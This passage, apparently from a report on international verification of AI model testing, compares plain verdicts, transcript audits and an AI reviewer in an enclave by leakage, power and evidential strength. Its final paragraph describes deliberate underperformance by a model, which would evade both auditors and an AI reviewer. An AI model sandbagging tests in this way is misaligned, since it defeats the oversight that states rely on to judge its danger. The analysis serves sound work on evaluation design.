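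With an AI reviewer, both states need to trust only its judgement, because the program that releases the result stops it from passing on anything else. The testing state has to believe that the reviewer would notice if a broken test produced a pass, and the tested state has to believe that it would not throw out a pass because the testing state disliked it. With human reviewers, each state must also trust its rival's official to keep quiet, which it has little reason to do. Each can at least rely on its own official's judgement, and that may reassure a sceptical minister more than any measured error rate. Third states don't get this reassurance because they have no official in the room.

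### The options compared

The table below assumes a 20 percent chance that half of the 100 runs are invalid, in which case even a dangerous model almost always passes. It also assumes that human readers recognise every invalid run and that the states repeat any test they find invalid. The lower figures for the AI reviewer allow for a 30 percent chance that it cannot recognise the fault. Power is the chance of failing a model with a true rate of 25 percent. The last column shows how strongly a pass supports a true rate of 15 percent over one of 25 percent.

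| Option | Most it can leak (bits) | Power | Evidence from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 1 | 72% | 3.3 to 1 |
| Verdict, 5 transcripts opened | 85,001 | 89% | 8.4 to 1 |
| Verdict, 20 transcripts opened | 340,001 | 90% | 8.9 to 1 |
| Verdict, AI review in the enclave | 1.58 | 84 to 90% | 5.5 to 8.9 to 1 |
| Verdict, officials read 20 transcripts | 1.58, plus what they remember | 90% | 8.9 to 1 |

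Opening five transcripts achieves almost as much as opening 20, because a fault this large is hard to miss. The larger audit is worth the extra leakage only if the states worry about faults that affect a tenth of the runs or fewer. An AI review leaks far less than either audit, and even with a serious blind spot it makes a pass considerably more convincing. The states could combine it with a small audit, which would also show whether the reviewer's conclusions were sound.

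The figures do not cover deliberate underperformance. A model that made a plausible attempt at every question but erred on purpose would produce 100 transcripts that look like genuine failures, and neither an auditor nor an AI reviewer could be relied on to notice. The tested state would know this when deciding how to cheat.
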